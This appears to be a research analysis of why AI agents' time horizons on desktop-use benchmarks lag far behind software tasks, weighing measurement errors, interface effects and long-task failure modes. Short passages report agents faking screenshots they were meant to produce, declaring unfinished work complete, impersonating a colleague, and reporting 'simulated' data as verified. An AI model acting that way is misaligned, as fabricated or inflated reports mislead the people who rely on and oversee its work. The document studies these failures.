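| 0.6 | METR's software tasks | 65% | 5 times shorter |
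| 0.25 | METR's cut-off for a usable horizon | 56% | 47 times shorter |
| About 0.15 | Video-MME, calculated from Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores | 54% | About 600 times shorter |
| 0.08 | Text-based work in the survey by Mertens and colleagues | 52% | More than 100,000 times shorter |

If Video-MME's short videos last one minute and its long ones 45, a curve through Gemini's two scores reaches 50% at about 27 hours of video. The questions have four options, and correcting for lucky guesses lowers the horizon to about 2.4 hours. The same correction would change the horizon much less if the curve were steep.

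Mertens and colleagues found an even flatter curve in their survey of text-based work. For all 41 models together, the 50% time horizon is about 100 hours and the 80% horizon is less than three seconds. A curve this flat makes both the horizons and their apparent growth rate misleading. The leading models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose by roughly ten points over 15 months, which at this slope is equivalent to a 43-fold increase in task length, or one doubling every 2.7 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

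Errors in their human times are unlikely to explain why their curve is so flat. When they fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, it was four times as steep, and their human times would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to account for the difference. The curve was also nearly flat for computing and mathematical jobs, so the field of work does not explain it either. The kind of task might explain it, because each model received all the necessary information in the prompt and answered in at most 700 words. METR's horizon may therefore not apply even to other kinds of software work.

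The time a task takes humans can also become a worse predictor of success as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, it seemed to predict GPT-4 Turbo's results well but did poorly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. When a model answers nearly every question correctly, its few remaining errors may come from faulty answer keys or other problems unrelated to how long the questions take.

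Unexpected failures on easy tasks can distort software horizons too. METR (2026) tested this by altering Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the results but made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, is a more puzzling case because it is so close to METR's own field. The price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed. In its list of the measure's limitations, METR notes that price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours and that the reason for the result is still unknown. But price does not directly measure working time, and neither does the length of a video, which a person can skip through. The SWE-Lancer and video results are therefore weaker evidence against time horizons than the survey's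 flat curve, because the survey's workers estimated how long each task takes.

Desktop tasks appear to meet the condition that video tasks fail. The slopes on OSWorld 2.0 are about 0.5 to 0.6, well above METR's cut-off, though they come from only 108 workflows. There is no similar estimate for WebArena.

### Different ways of timing people

METR's software times come mostly from timing paid professionals, but for 29% of the tasks an expert estimated the time. OSWorld's times come from students using unfamiliar applications, and OSWorld 2.0's are annotators' estimates. A minute in one benchmark may therefore represent more or less work than a minute in another.

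METR found that about 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four. For the average of three successful attempts, the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.8.

Random errors in recorded task times partly cancel over a whole suite, but they still bias the best models' horizons upward, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too high. METR's rough correction shortens these horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

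Errors that affect all tasks in the same direction do not cancel out. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, such an error could change software horizons by a factor of 2.3 but hardly affected doubling times. Comparisons of growth rates between domains are therefore much more reliable than comparisons of horizons.

METR counted failed human attempts for OSWorld but not for the software tasks. Counting them for both would widen a 50-fold gap to between 64-fold and 74-fold. METR's use of the geometric mean of several people's times matters less, because the ordinary average would be only about 25% higher.

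The choice of whose working time to measure could matter more than any of this. If the ratios from METR's small comparison of contractors and maintainers held generally, converting software horizons to maintainers' time, with desktop horizons unchanged, would shrink a 50-fold gap to between 3-fold and 10-fold.

That would not be a fair comparison for early 2025, because the students who did the OSWorld tasks were also newcomers. It is fairer for 2026, because the times for OSWorld 2.0 assume a person who knows the software. But even a skilled accountant who opens someone else's expense claim has to read the rules and find the receipts. The times for OSWorld 2.0 therefore include at least some of the newcomer's work that makes METR's software tasks long.

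### Which tasks become benchmarks

Nathan Witkin criticizes the software horizon more broadly in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR's tasks are too artificial, and its data on human completion times too poor, to support any conclusion about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

Witkin's evidence on artificial tasks comes from METR's original paper. METR rated its tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a result that a program cannot fully score. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result, because the messier tasks are closer to real engineering.

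He also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. Of the 35 groups of HCAST tasks that he could identify in the benchmark, 11 had public solutions and another 10 were public without their solutions. METR later checked the effect by leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the current suite. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to about seven hours. Nearly all of that drop came from a few research problems in RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the model may simply be good at optimisation problems, in which case the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

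Witkin's most serious criticism concerns the people METR timed. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and he counts only about three successful attempts per task. He also objects that METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly. If they did, METR would have overestimated both the length of software tasks and the agents' time horizons.

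The bonuses, however, rewarded speed. The person who finished a task fastest earned an extra hour's pay for every hour the task took on average. Epoch AI thinks the payments encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to more profitable tasks. A bias in who was timed would have to make people about 50 times too slow to explain the whole gap with desktop use. Nothing in Witkin's critique suggests an error that large, though he is right that three people from one network cannot represent all engineers.

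METR accepts much of the criticism that its tasks are artificial. Like most benchmark developers, it mainly writes tasks that models cannot yet do but may be able to do within one or two years. Its tasks are self-contained, and none involves a conversation with a person. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks.

These problems would produce a false gap only if they affected software more than desktop use. They probably do to some extent, because AI developers have had far more scorable software tasks to train models on. But the desktop benchmarks also have clear goals and mostly use programs to check the final state. Replacing both sets of tasks with messy real work would probably shorten both horizons, but no one has measured which would shrink more.

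Epoch AI raises a different objection in an essay on why so much short work remained unautomated when agents could already do hour-long software tasks. Its main explanation is that horizons vary by orders of magnitude depending on which tasks are chosen, even among tasks people do on a computer. By one speculative calculation, chess programs of the early 1990s had horizons of hours or days. In 2025, language models could find information in texts that would take a person days to read, but the best systems failed more than half of OSWorld's two-minute tasks.

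On this view, neither "computer work" nor "desktop use" has a single horizon. A benchmark of searches through long documents would have given desktop agents a far longer horizon than OSWorld did. This counts against treating each domain's horizon as a fixed property, but it supports the idea that agents' abilities really are uneven.

Epoch AI also points out that the required reliability can change a horizon as much as the choice of domain. By a rough extrapolation, the best software horizon at the time fell from about an hour at 50% success to less than a minute at 99%. The ratio between two domains' horizons is the same at every success rate only if their slopes are equal. Suppose that at 50% success, software has a 100-minute horizon and desktop use has a two-minute horizon, a 50-fold gap. If the software slope is 0.6, the gap at 80% success is about 22-fold with a desktop slope of 1.2,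 and about 250-fold with a desktop slope of 0.3.

Comparisons at 50% are also safer than comparisons at 80% because METR's 80% horizons may be inaccurate. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) finds that four statistical models fit METR's data equally well and agree about past horizons, though their forecasts differ widely. But he argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

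### How much of the gap these errors could remove

The table applies each error separately to a 50-fold gap, which is within the estimated ranges for both early 2025 and 2026. The first two rows use ErnestScribbler's results and the next four use METR's. The last row uses the calculation from OSWorld scores in early 2025.

| Source of error | Effect on the horizon | A 50-fold gap becomes |
|---|---|---|
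| Software task lengths all too long or too short | Software changes by a factor of 2.3 | 22 to 115 |
| Failed human attempts at software tasks | Software 28% to 47% longer | 64 to 74 |
| Random errors in software task lengths | Software up to 60% shorter | 20 to 50 |
| Shape of the success curve | Software up to 35% shorter | 33 to 50 |
| Choice of software tasks | Software changes by a factor of about 2 | 25 to 100 |
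| Public tasks left out, for Opus 4.6 | Software 40% shorter | 30 |
| Desktop slope half or double the assumed 0.6 | Desktop 32% shorter to 21% longer | 41 to 73 |

None of these errors alone comes close to removing the gap, but several together could change it much more. If the desktop benchmarks have timing and task-selection errors as large as those in software, and all four errors exaggerate the gap, correcting them would reduce it by a factor of 21, from 50-fold to about 2.4-fold. If the errors are independent, they would partly cancel, and correcting them would typically change the gap by a factor of about 4.6, to either about 11-fold or about 230-fold.

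METR's results depend heavily on which 228 tasks it happened to include, because running an agent again on the same task adds little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

Comparing success rates directly avoids some of these problems. Claude Opus 4.7 completed only a fifth of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes. If it had the same 12-hour software horizon as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, it would complete a fifth of software tasks that take a person about 60 hours. Using the bottom of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 reduces this to 26 hours. Timing errors alone could explain the difference only if the annotators had underestimated the length of the desktop workflows by a factor of at least 35.

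Biased selection is harder to rule out. The short workflows in OSWorld 2.0 may be much harder for an agent than ordinary office tasks of the same length. METR also selects difficult tasks, but the two selections may not have been equally strict. Opus 4.8 has similar horizons on the original OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, which suggests that the result does not depend on one unusual set of tasks. A random sample of office work would be better evidence.

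Smaller differences can't be distinguished from the same errors, including any sign that the gap narrowed between early 2025 and autumn 2026. METR notes that comparisons between models on the same suite are somewhat more precise, because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Comparisons between domains don't have this advantage, because they involve different tasks and different people being timed.

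## Whether perception and interface handling explain the gap

Evidence from 2024 supported fairly well the view that agents have shorter time horizons on desktop tasks than on software tasks simply because they are bad at seeing a screen and using a mouse. On this view, a model that can plan a day of programming can also plan an expense claim, but it misreads the form or clicks beside the button. Desktop horizons should therefore catch up with software once agents can see and click accurately, or can work through text. By 2026, however, misplaced clicks explained few failures, and GPT-5.5 completed about as many OSWorld tasks from screenshots as from a command line.

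Some researchers still think perception and interface handling explain the gap. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that agents in graphical interfaces are limited by how reliably they can find and operate the right controls over a long workflow.

### How an agent clicks a button

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) traced each stage of Agent S2, then the leading open-source system on OSWorld. At the start of a task, the agent looks up descriptions of similar tasks. It then takes a screenshot, and a large language model plans the next step, such as opening a menu. A smaller grounding model turns the plan into screen coordinates, and the harness clicks there. The agent takes another screenshot, and the large model checks whether the click had the intended effect. The loop repeats until the agent finishes, decides the task is impossible or reaches its 50-step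 limit.

The planner can misread the screen, the grounding model can pick the wrong spot, and the reflection step can miss either mistake. Even small error rates matter because desktop tasks take many actions. Claude Opus 4.7 made about 30 tool calls per task on OSWorld and 318 on OSWorld 2.0. If one call in a hundred went wrong and the agent never corrected the error, it would complete 74% of 30-call tasks but only 4% of 318-call tasks. Agents do correct some errors, so the real effect is smaller.

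Abhyankar and colleagues timed Agent S2 on 37 OSWorld tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the large model. Planning and reflection took 75% to 94% of the time, depending on the application, while grounding took 3% to 6%. A computer-use agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a task that takes a person less than 30 seconds. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones because each prompt included the history of all previous steps.

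These timings don't show that planning causes most failures, since a step's duration doesn't establish whether it was correct. They also don't fully separate reasoning from perception, because the large model reads the screenshots while it plans and reflects. Slowness alone doesn't shorten a time horizon.

Slowness causes failures when the screen changes while the agent is thinking. In XLANG Lab's OSWorld 2.0, for example, agents missed a moving pop-up. One of Agent S2's 50-step tasks took more than 40 minutes, or about 48 seconds per step. In 48 seconds, a pop-up drifting at 20 pixels a second would move 960 pixels, half the width of a standard screen.

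Tasks with a continuously changing screen are too rare to explain the low scores on that benchmark, making up only six of its 108 workflows. Even if Claude Opus 4.8 failed all six solely because it reacted too slowly, instant reactions would raise its binary score from 20.6% to just 26.2% and lengthen its estimated 50% horizon by about 40%. Delay matters far more in driving, where the surroundings change constantly.

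### Clicking in 2024 and 2026

OSWorld (2024) examined 550 failed attempts and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them. METR later cited this figure as the share of failures caused by inaccurate clicks. That is a stronger claim, because an attempt can include an inaccurate click and fail for another reason.

*OSWorld* reports that GPT-4V completed 5.3% of the tasks from screenshots alone and 12.2% when it also received the accessibility tree, a text description of the screen. Drawing numbered boxes around the controls, so that the model could choose a number instead of coordinates, gave 11.8%. But adding the tree to screenshots lowered Gemini Pro Vision's score from 5.8% to 3.5%.

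Agents were also much better at tasks that suit a command line. With both screenshots and the accessibility tree, GPT-4o completed 42% of operating system tasks but only 6% of office software tasks. People completed 75% and 72%, so the office tasks were only slightly harder for them.

By August 2026, clicking was much more accurate. Claude Fable 5 scored 86% on Yutori's leaderboard using only screenshots. The median OSWorld task needs at least six actions, and an agent that never corrected a mistake would have to get each of six actions right 97.5% of the time to match that score. Fable 5 may misclick more than 2.5% of the time if it notices and tries again, but few of its misclicks can be making it fail the task.

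Some tests of grounding alone now underrate the better models. ScreenSpot-v2 counts a click as correct if it lands inside a box drawn around the target. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) finds that some clicks marked wrong would have worked, for example because the page had a second button with the same function. About 21% of the rejected clicks would have worked in cases involving three larger grounding models, compared with 3% in cases involving only smaller ones. A larger model with a measured accuracy of 90% would therefore have a true accuracy of about 92%.

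Grounding errors also account for few failures on longer tasks. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WeaveBench*, classified 1,735 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 at tasks that combine graphical programs with a command line. Visual grounding errors caused fewer than 4% of the failures.

That figure probably understates the trouble agents have with graphical interfaces, because an agent that avoids clicking will make few clicking errors even if it is bad at clicking. In 17.6% of the failures, the agent faked a screenshot or other image that it was supposed to produce with the real program. Li and colleagues also observed agents using commands instead of the graphical tools.

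Li and colleagues contradict themselves on whether perception is the bottleneck. They conclude that it isn't, but also call the graphical side "the binding constraint" because, they say, the two most graphical fields had the lowest pass rates for every capable model. Their results don't support the second claim. GPT-5.5 had its highest pass rate, 40%, in design, which is one of those two fields.

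### The same tasks with and without a screen

The most direct test is to give one model the same tasks through different interfaces. Li and colleagues did this on OSWorld with GPT-5.5. One agent saw screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard, while the other worked without seeing the screen, using only commands and code, including a programming interface that controlled the browser. A separate copy of GPT-5.5 judged whether each agent had achieved what the user wanted. It could inspect the virtual machine and the official scoring rules, and the researchers reviewed its reasoning by hand.

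The command-line agent completed 79.1% of the tasks and the screenshot agent 77.3%. The command-line agent took about half as many steps, 14.3 per task compared with 29.0. It did better in the image editor GIMP (58% compared with 42%), but the screenshot agent did better in the word processor LibreOffice Writer (87% compared with 78%). With the corrected median human time of 155 seconds and a slope of 0.6, the overall scores imply horizons of about 12 minutes for the command-line agent and 11 minutes for the screenshot agent.

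An agent that cannot see the screen can do well on OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, partly because many of the tasks can be scripted. A review by Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and that in another 30% scripts can replace much of the intended clicking. One task, filling each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it, can be done in a few lines of Python. A higher OSWorld score may therefore reflect better scripting rather than better use of the interface. On the leaderboard Epoch AI examined, agents with code tools scored considerably higher than those limited to the graphical interface.

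Other comparisons give mixed results. Zhou and colleagues tested screenshot and command-line agents on the same 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, with the same goals, starting points and checks. The best screenshot agent completed 59.1% of the tasks, while the best command-line agent completed 48.2% with its original set of prepared commands and 69.3% after the researchers added more. They used the benchmark's own checks to guide these additions, so the expanded set may work better on the benchmark than on new tasks.

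*OpenComputer* (2026) compares agents on 343 tasks that can be done through either a graphical interface or the command line. The graphical agents, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed more of the tasks, but the command-line agent, Claude Code, was faster. It averaged 141 seconds per task, compared with 288 for GPT-5.4 and 622 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found a much larger advantage for commands on phones. Every command-line agent beat every graphical one, and the average difference was about 52 percentage points on tasks such as ranking or totalling many items. But the 45 tasks were chosen to favour commands. The graphical agents also used fairly small models, whereas the command-line agents included Claude Opus 4.7, so the result reflects the choice of models as well as the interface.

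*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) avoids that problem by giving the same Gemini Flash model the same operations through either a graphical or a programming interface. Across four competitions, the scores differed by less than four points out of 100, and the graphical interface did better in two of them.

Success rates can be converted into a rough ratio between horizons even without human times. If every task is the same length and the slope is the same for both interfaces, then:

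horizon ratio = (odds of success with the alternative / odds of success with the graphical interface)^(ln 2 / β)

The exponent is about 1.16 at β = 0.6. The table applies the formula to the comparisons that report both success rates. Its last two rows come from older benchmarks, cited by Li and colleagues, that let agents call a program's functions directly as well as click.

| Test | Graphical interface | Alternative | Horizon multiplied by |
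|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld in 2024, GPT-4V | 5.3% | 12.2% with page structure added | 2.9 |
| OSWorld in 2026, GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 79.1% with commands only | 1.1 |
| Zhou and colleagues, best agents | 59.1% | 48.2% with the original commands | 0.6 |
| Zhou and colleagues, best agents | 59.1% | 69.3% with more commands | 1.7 |
| OSWorld-MCP | 40.1% | 43.3% with both interfaces | 1.2 |
| MCPWorld | 70.7% | 75.1% with both interfaces | 1.3 |

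The largest effect is from 2024, when models were worst at reading screens. It is also the least certain, because the scores are far from 50%. In the other rows, the best alternative lengthens the horizon by less than a factor of two.

The benefit from combining interfaces appears far larger on WeaveBench, for which Li and colleagues accepted only tasks that require both. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 35.1% of the 114 tasks with both interfaces, 3.5% with commands alone and 1.8% with the graphical interface alone. Because of how the tasks were selected, the difference is weak evidence of the benefit in ordinary desktop work.

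The graphical score was low because screenshots filled the model's context window, the amount of material it can process at once, before the agent could finish. Text takes up less of the window, so screenshots may be a bigger handicap on long tasks than on OSWorld's short ones.

The choice of harness mattered more than most of the interface changes in the table. Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% of WeaveBench tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code but 13.2% in OpenAI's Codex CLI, although both gave it the same tools for using the screen. By the same formula, this gap is almost a sixfold difference in horizon. Some of the apparent weakness with screens may therefore come from a poor match between model and harness.

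### Why reading web pages as text did not help more

METR itself raised the main objection to the idea that poor perception explains the gap. Agents on WebArena could read the page structure as text, yet their time horizon there in early 2025 was still about 50 times shorter than in software. If their main problem was seeing the screen, they should have done much better.

Defenders of the view can reply that text solves only part of the problem, because the agent still has to work one action at a time through a website's menus and forms, and the page structure can be hard to use. In OSWorld, the unfiltered accessibility tree can run to millions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). When Abhyankar and colleagues added the tree to Agent S2's screenshots, a spreadsheet task went from 14 steps to the 50-step limit, while an image-editing task fell from 49 steps to 17. These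 are single tasks, but they show that adding a text description can make an interface either harder or easier to use.

WebArena is therefore good evidence that vision alone doesn't explain the gap, but weaker evidence that graphical interfaces in general don't. The OSWorld test with GPT-5.5 is more informative about graphical interfaces, because its command-line agent could avoid menus and forms as well as screen images.

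WebArena's tasks are also too short to measure a long horizon well. In a sample of 100 that OSWorld's developers gave to students, the median time was 35 seconds and the success rate was 88%. Dividing the median time by the success rate, as METR does for OSWorld, gives about 40 seconds. At a slope of 0.6, an agent with a 100-minute horizon would complete about 99% of such tasks, far more than the students did. Unclear instructions or scoring errors could easily keep an agent from reaching that score.

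Still, this ceiling cannot explain the whole result. WebArena's estimated horizon of one to two and a half minutes corresponds to a score of only 59% to 76% on 40-second tasks. The agents were failing many tasks that people could do. OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks are long enough to avoid this ceiling, also implies horizons far shorter than those for software.

### How much of the gap a better interface removes

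Evidence from 2026 suggests that a better interface would lengthen desktop horizons by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.7, which would reduce a 50-fold gap with software to 30- to 45-fold. If the true slope were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the upper estimate would be 2.8 and the remaining gap about 18-fold.

A comparison with METR's software results also suggests that perception and interface handling do not fully explain the gap. Using only commands and no screen, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 12 minutes on OSWorld, while GPT-5, an older model, had a software horizon of 3.6 hours. If GPT-5.5 is at least as good at software as GPT-5, its software horizon is at least 18 times its OSWorld horizon. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld tasks. If GPT-5.5 failed all of these, excluding them raises its command-line horizon to about 25 minutes, which still leaves more than an eightfold gap.

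The 2026 desktop horizons also include much of the benefit of working through text already. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, and Opus 4.7 spent 37%. Clicking has become far more accurate since 2024, but the gap with software has narrowed little, if at all, since early 2025. If misplaced clicks were the main cause of the gap, desktop horizons should have gained substantially on software horizons.

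Some tasks, such as checking whether a video edit looks right, require an agent to see the result and cannot be done through commands alone. But the 45 OSWorld 2.0 workflows that depend on precise visual judgment were not especially hard for GPT-5.5, whose partial score was 51.2% on them and 49.5% overall. Opus 4.7 scored somewhat lower on them, at 43.9% compared with about 49% overall.

The largest uncertainty is about long workflows. The OSWorld comparison with GPT-5.5 mostly covers tasks that take a person a few minutes, which are too short for screenshots to fill an agent's context window as they did on WeaveBench. Running the same comparison on OSWorld 2.0 workflows that can be completed through either interface would show whether the disadvantage of using a screen grows with workflow length.

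## Whether a general weakness on long tasks explains the gap

Another explanation is that agents in every domain lose track of instructions, forget what they have found and leave mistakes uncorrected, and that longer tasks give them more chances to do so. The evidence for this shared weakness is fairly good. But it can explain why time horizons are 50 times shorter on the desktop than in software work only if agents also make more errors on the desktop or recover from fewer of them.

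### How errors add up

Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal error in every hour's worth of human work, however much of the task it has already done. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, proposed this model in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). It is the same assumption METR makes for driving. The 50% time horizon h then works like the half-life of a radioactive element, and the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is:

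P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a 16-hour horizon would lose about 4% of its remaining successful runs with each further hour of work. A 40-hour project is 2.5 half-lives long, so the agent would complete 18% of such projects. Its 80% horizon would be about 5 hours. METR's logistic curve gives different figures for the same agent:

| Human time of the task | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve, slope 0.6 |
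|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 92% |
| 5 hours | 81% | 73% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 31% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | Under 0.1% | 12% |

With a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a 50% chance becomes 25% after one doubling and about 6% after two. On the logistic curve, success falls much more gradually beyond the 50% horizon. The two models therefore differ most on long projects, where there is the least data.

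The logistic curve fits METR's results better than a constant failure rate does. Under a constant failure rate, the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times as long, and their curve could have produced a ratio of three if the data had supported one.

A logistic curve also fits GPT-5.5's results on OSWorld 2.0 better than a constant failure rate does. GPT-5.5 completed six of the 25 shortest workflows and four of the 24 in the middle group. The best-fitting constant failure rate predicts about 13 successes in the first group and one or two in the second, while a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 predicts about seven and two.

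A constant failure rate could still hold within each task if some tasks are much more error-prone than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 64 hours on half of its tasks and four hours on the rest. It would complete 45% of 16-hour tasks and 32% of 40-hour tasks. A single failure rate that matched the 16-hour result would predict only 14% for 40-hour tasks. METR's data contain such differences, since an agent's attempts at the same task tend to all succeed or all fail.

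When researchers lengthen one kind of task without changing anything else, success can fall faster than a constant chance of success per step would predict. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, analysed 10,664 runs by nine models on four kinds of artificial task, such as keeping track of account balances. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant chance of success per step fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop. Yet in long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

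In one of Mittal's tasks, the agent follows a hidden chain in which each link reveals the next. The model Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded on chains of four links and succeeded 87% of the time on chains of eight. At a constant failure rate, it would have succeeded on 76% of chains of 16, but it succeeded on only 13%. This suggests that agents can get worse as a run goes on, which METR's curve could not show because it compares different tasks. The study deserves limited weight because it has a single author and tests mostly older models.

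### How agents fail on long desktop workflows

XLANG Lab read the OSWorld 2.0 runs to find out how agents failed, and describes five recurring problems:

- Agents miss or lose information. In a purchase-order workflow, new chat messages change the budget and the permitted vendors while the agent is working, but it keeps to the old rules.
- They act too slowly for a changing screen, as with the moving pop-up.
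- They lack knowledge of specialised work. From an engineering drawing, agents built a bracket that looked plausible but had the wrong geometry.
- They submit work without checking it, or notice a problem and carry on.
- They forget details gathered early in a run, partly because they keep them only in their own compressed reasoning.

Losing information, skipping checks and forgetting should all cause more failures as tasks lengthen. Slow reactions and missing knowledge can cause failure just as easily on short tasks, so a general weakness on long tasks explains only some of the problems XLANG Lab lists. The lab does not count how often each one occurs.

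It did measure how agents spend their effort, by classifying each run in blocks of five steps. Recovering from errors and repairing them took less than 7% of the effort for every model. Checking results, counted separately, took about 10% on average. According to a separate set of labels, 85% of GPT-5.5's runs and 84% of Claude Opus 4.7's ended with something wrong in the final result, so a lack of errors doesn't explain why these agents spent so little effort on repair.

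The same labels suggest agents usually stop too early. GPT-5.5 stopped or declared the work finished with important parts undone in 83% of its runs, and a cap on steps or time seriously limited it in only one of 108. Opus 4.7 stopped early in 80% of its runs, and a cap limited it in 24%. GPT-5.5 assigned the labels, including those for its own runs, and people then checked them. In about 40% of each model's runs, the labels also flag a possible mismatch between the agent's work and what the environment or scoring recorded, so some of these failures may not be the agent's fault.

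XLANG Lab concludes that basic control of the interface is no longer the main problem. Its own labels make this less certain for Opus 4.7, which misread the screen or had trouble locating things on it in 46% of its runs, compared with 20% for GPT-5.5. The agent may have recovered from these problems or failed for another reason, but they are common enough that perception could still be a major cause of Opus 4.7's failures.

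XLANG Lab says agents do worst when they have to find and keep track of information that the instructions leave out, but the scores give this little support. Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 50.4% on the 43 workflows that require inferring unstated information, slightly above its overall average of about 49%. It scored lower on workflows that require following a tutorial (43.2%) and on editing images, video and other media (44.0%). XLANG Lab relies more on its reading of individual runs, and warns that the raw scores can mislead because an agent may fail before it reaches the hard part of the task or find a shortcut around it.

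It also reports that partial scores stay high on the longest workflows while completion falls to zero, which would suggest that agents do most of the work but lose track of a few details. But XLANG Lab breaks down only completion rates by length, not partial scores. Its difficulty ratings suggest otherwise, since most workflows longer than two hours were hard for agents on average, though the weakest models lower that average.

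The results also don't fit a steady loss of details. If Claude Opus 4.8 had an independent 55% chance of passing each of a workflow's 27 or so checkpoints, it would complete about one workflow in ten million, but it completed one in five. The checkpoints it passed are therefore concentrated in certain workflows, which again suggests that tasks differ greatly in difficulty for reasons other than length.

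### Similar failures in other domains

Stronger evidence for a general weakness would come from lengthening tasks in several domains and observing what goes wrong. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, testing GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on tasks involving websites, a command-line shell, databases and simulated robot arms. Of the 3,132 runs they collected, 1,995 failed.

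The researchers started with short tasks that agents could do, then lengthened them by adding steps or joining several tasks together. In one web task, the agent has to find out what customers think of a brush and how much the latest cancelled and pending orders cost. As tasks got longer, success rates in every domain held steady or fell gradually, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came very early for web tasks and much later for shell and database tasks.

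The robot tasks had four levels of length. GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and then 7% on the longest, and Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 96% to 4%. If each of the longest tasks were four of the shortest in a row, and errors were independent, GPT-5-mini would have succeeded on about 74% of them.

Perception problems cannot explain the decline with these robots, because the agent received the positions of three coloured cubes as text. It wrote a complete plan from four commands: return to the starting position, move, grasp and release. In one failed run, it tried to pick up a second cube while the gripper was still holding the first. However, the test did not let the agent watch the arm and correct its plan.

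A language model classified the failures, after agreeing closely with a human expert on 40 of them. Planning errors dominated in three domains:

| Domain | Success rate | Failures from planning errors |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 24% | 75% |
| Command-line shell | 40% | 37% |
| Databases | 37% | 79% |
| Simulated robot arms | 42% | 95% |

Shell failures were more varied, with 26% involving misunderstood instructions, 17% involving problems with the environment and 15% involving limited memory. Memory limits also caused failures much more often in some models than in others, accounting for 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2% of Claude 4 Sonnet's.

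Wang, Bai and colleagues claim that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks lengthen. They break the failures down by domain and model but not by task length, so their results do not establish this. The results also do not reliably show in which domain agents fail first, because the recommended way to lengthen tasks differed by domain and an added step can represent very different amounts of work. Shell and database tasks were to be lengthened by inserting steps, and web and robot tasks by joining separate tasks. Joined tasks also resemble the bundles that METR does not count as truly long.

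Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) review 27 papers on agent failures in *Beyond the Leaderboard* and also find that success falls faster than task length alone would suggest. In one study they cite, web agents completed 40% to 50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history of interaction, even though the necessary information was still available. In another, coding agents in long conversations reread files and repeated commands that had already failed. Similar behaviour in web and software work makes a shared weakness more plausible.

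### Early mistakes that nobody corrects

A run that goes wrong at the start may look normal for a long time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored, then download it and start a server. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

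To find out where such errors begin, Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Most tasks were research questions, and some involved programming. In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the mistake that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. Across all 95 runs, about 42% of these mistakes were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were invented facts or results.

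In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence that the agent was mistaken before the run failed. The agents acted on that evidence in only seven of these runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and continued anyway. One agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 29 runs something flagged a problem, but the agent's response never fully corrected the original mistake. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind the problem.

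An agent's first mistake can come early even if agents are no weaker at the start of a run. If three errors fall at random points, the first comes before the 21% mark half the time. The failure to use contrary evidence is more informative, because it explains how one error can spoil the rest of the run.

The sample has serious limits as evidence about long tasks. It contains only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents catch their mistakes and succeed. Many runs were short, with a median of nine steps in the most common system. No person systematically checked Claude's labels. Claude placed the original mistake within one step of an existing human label in 59% of the 88 runs, but the human labels mark the decisive mistake, which may come later than the original one.

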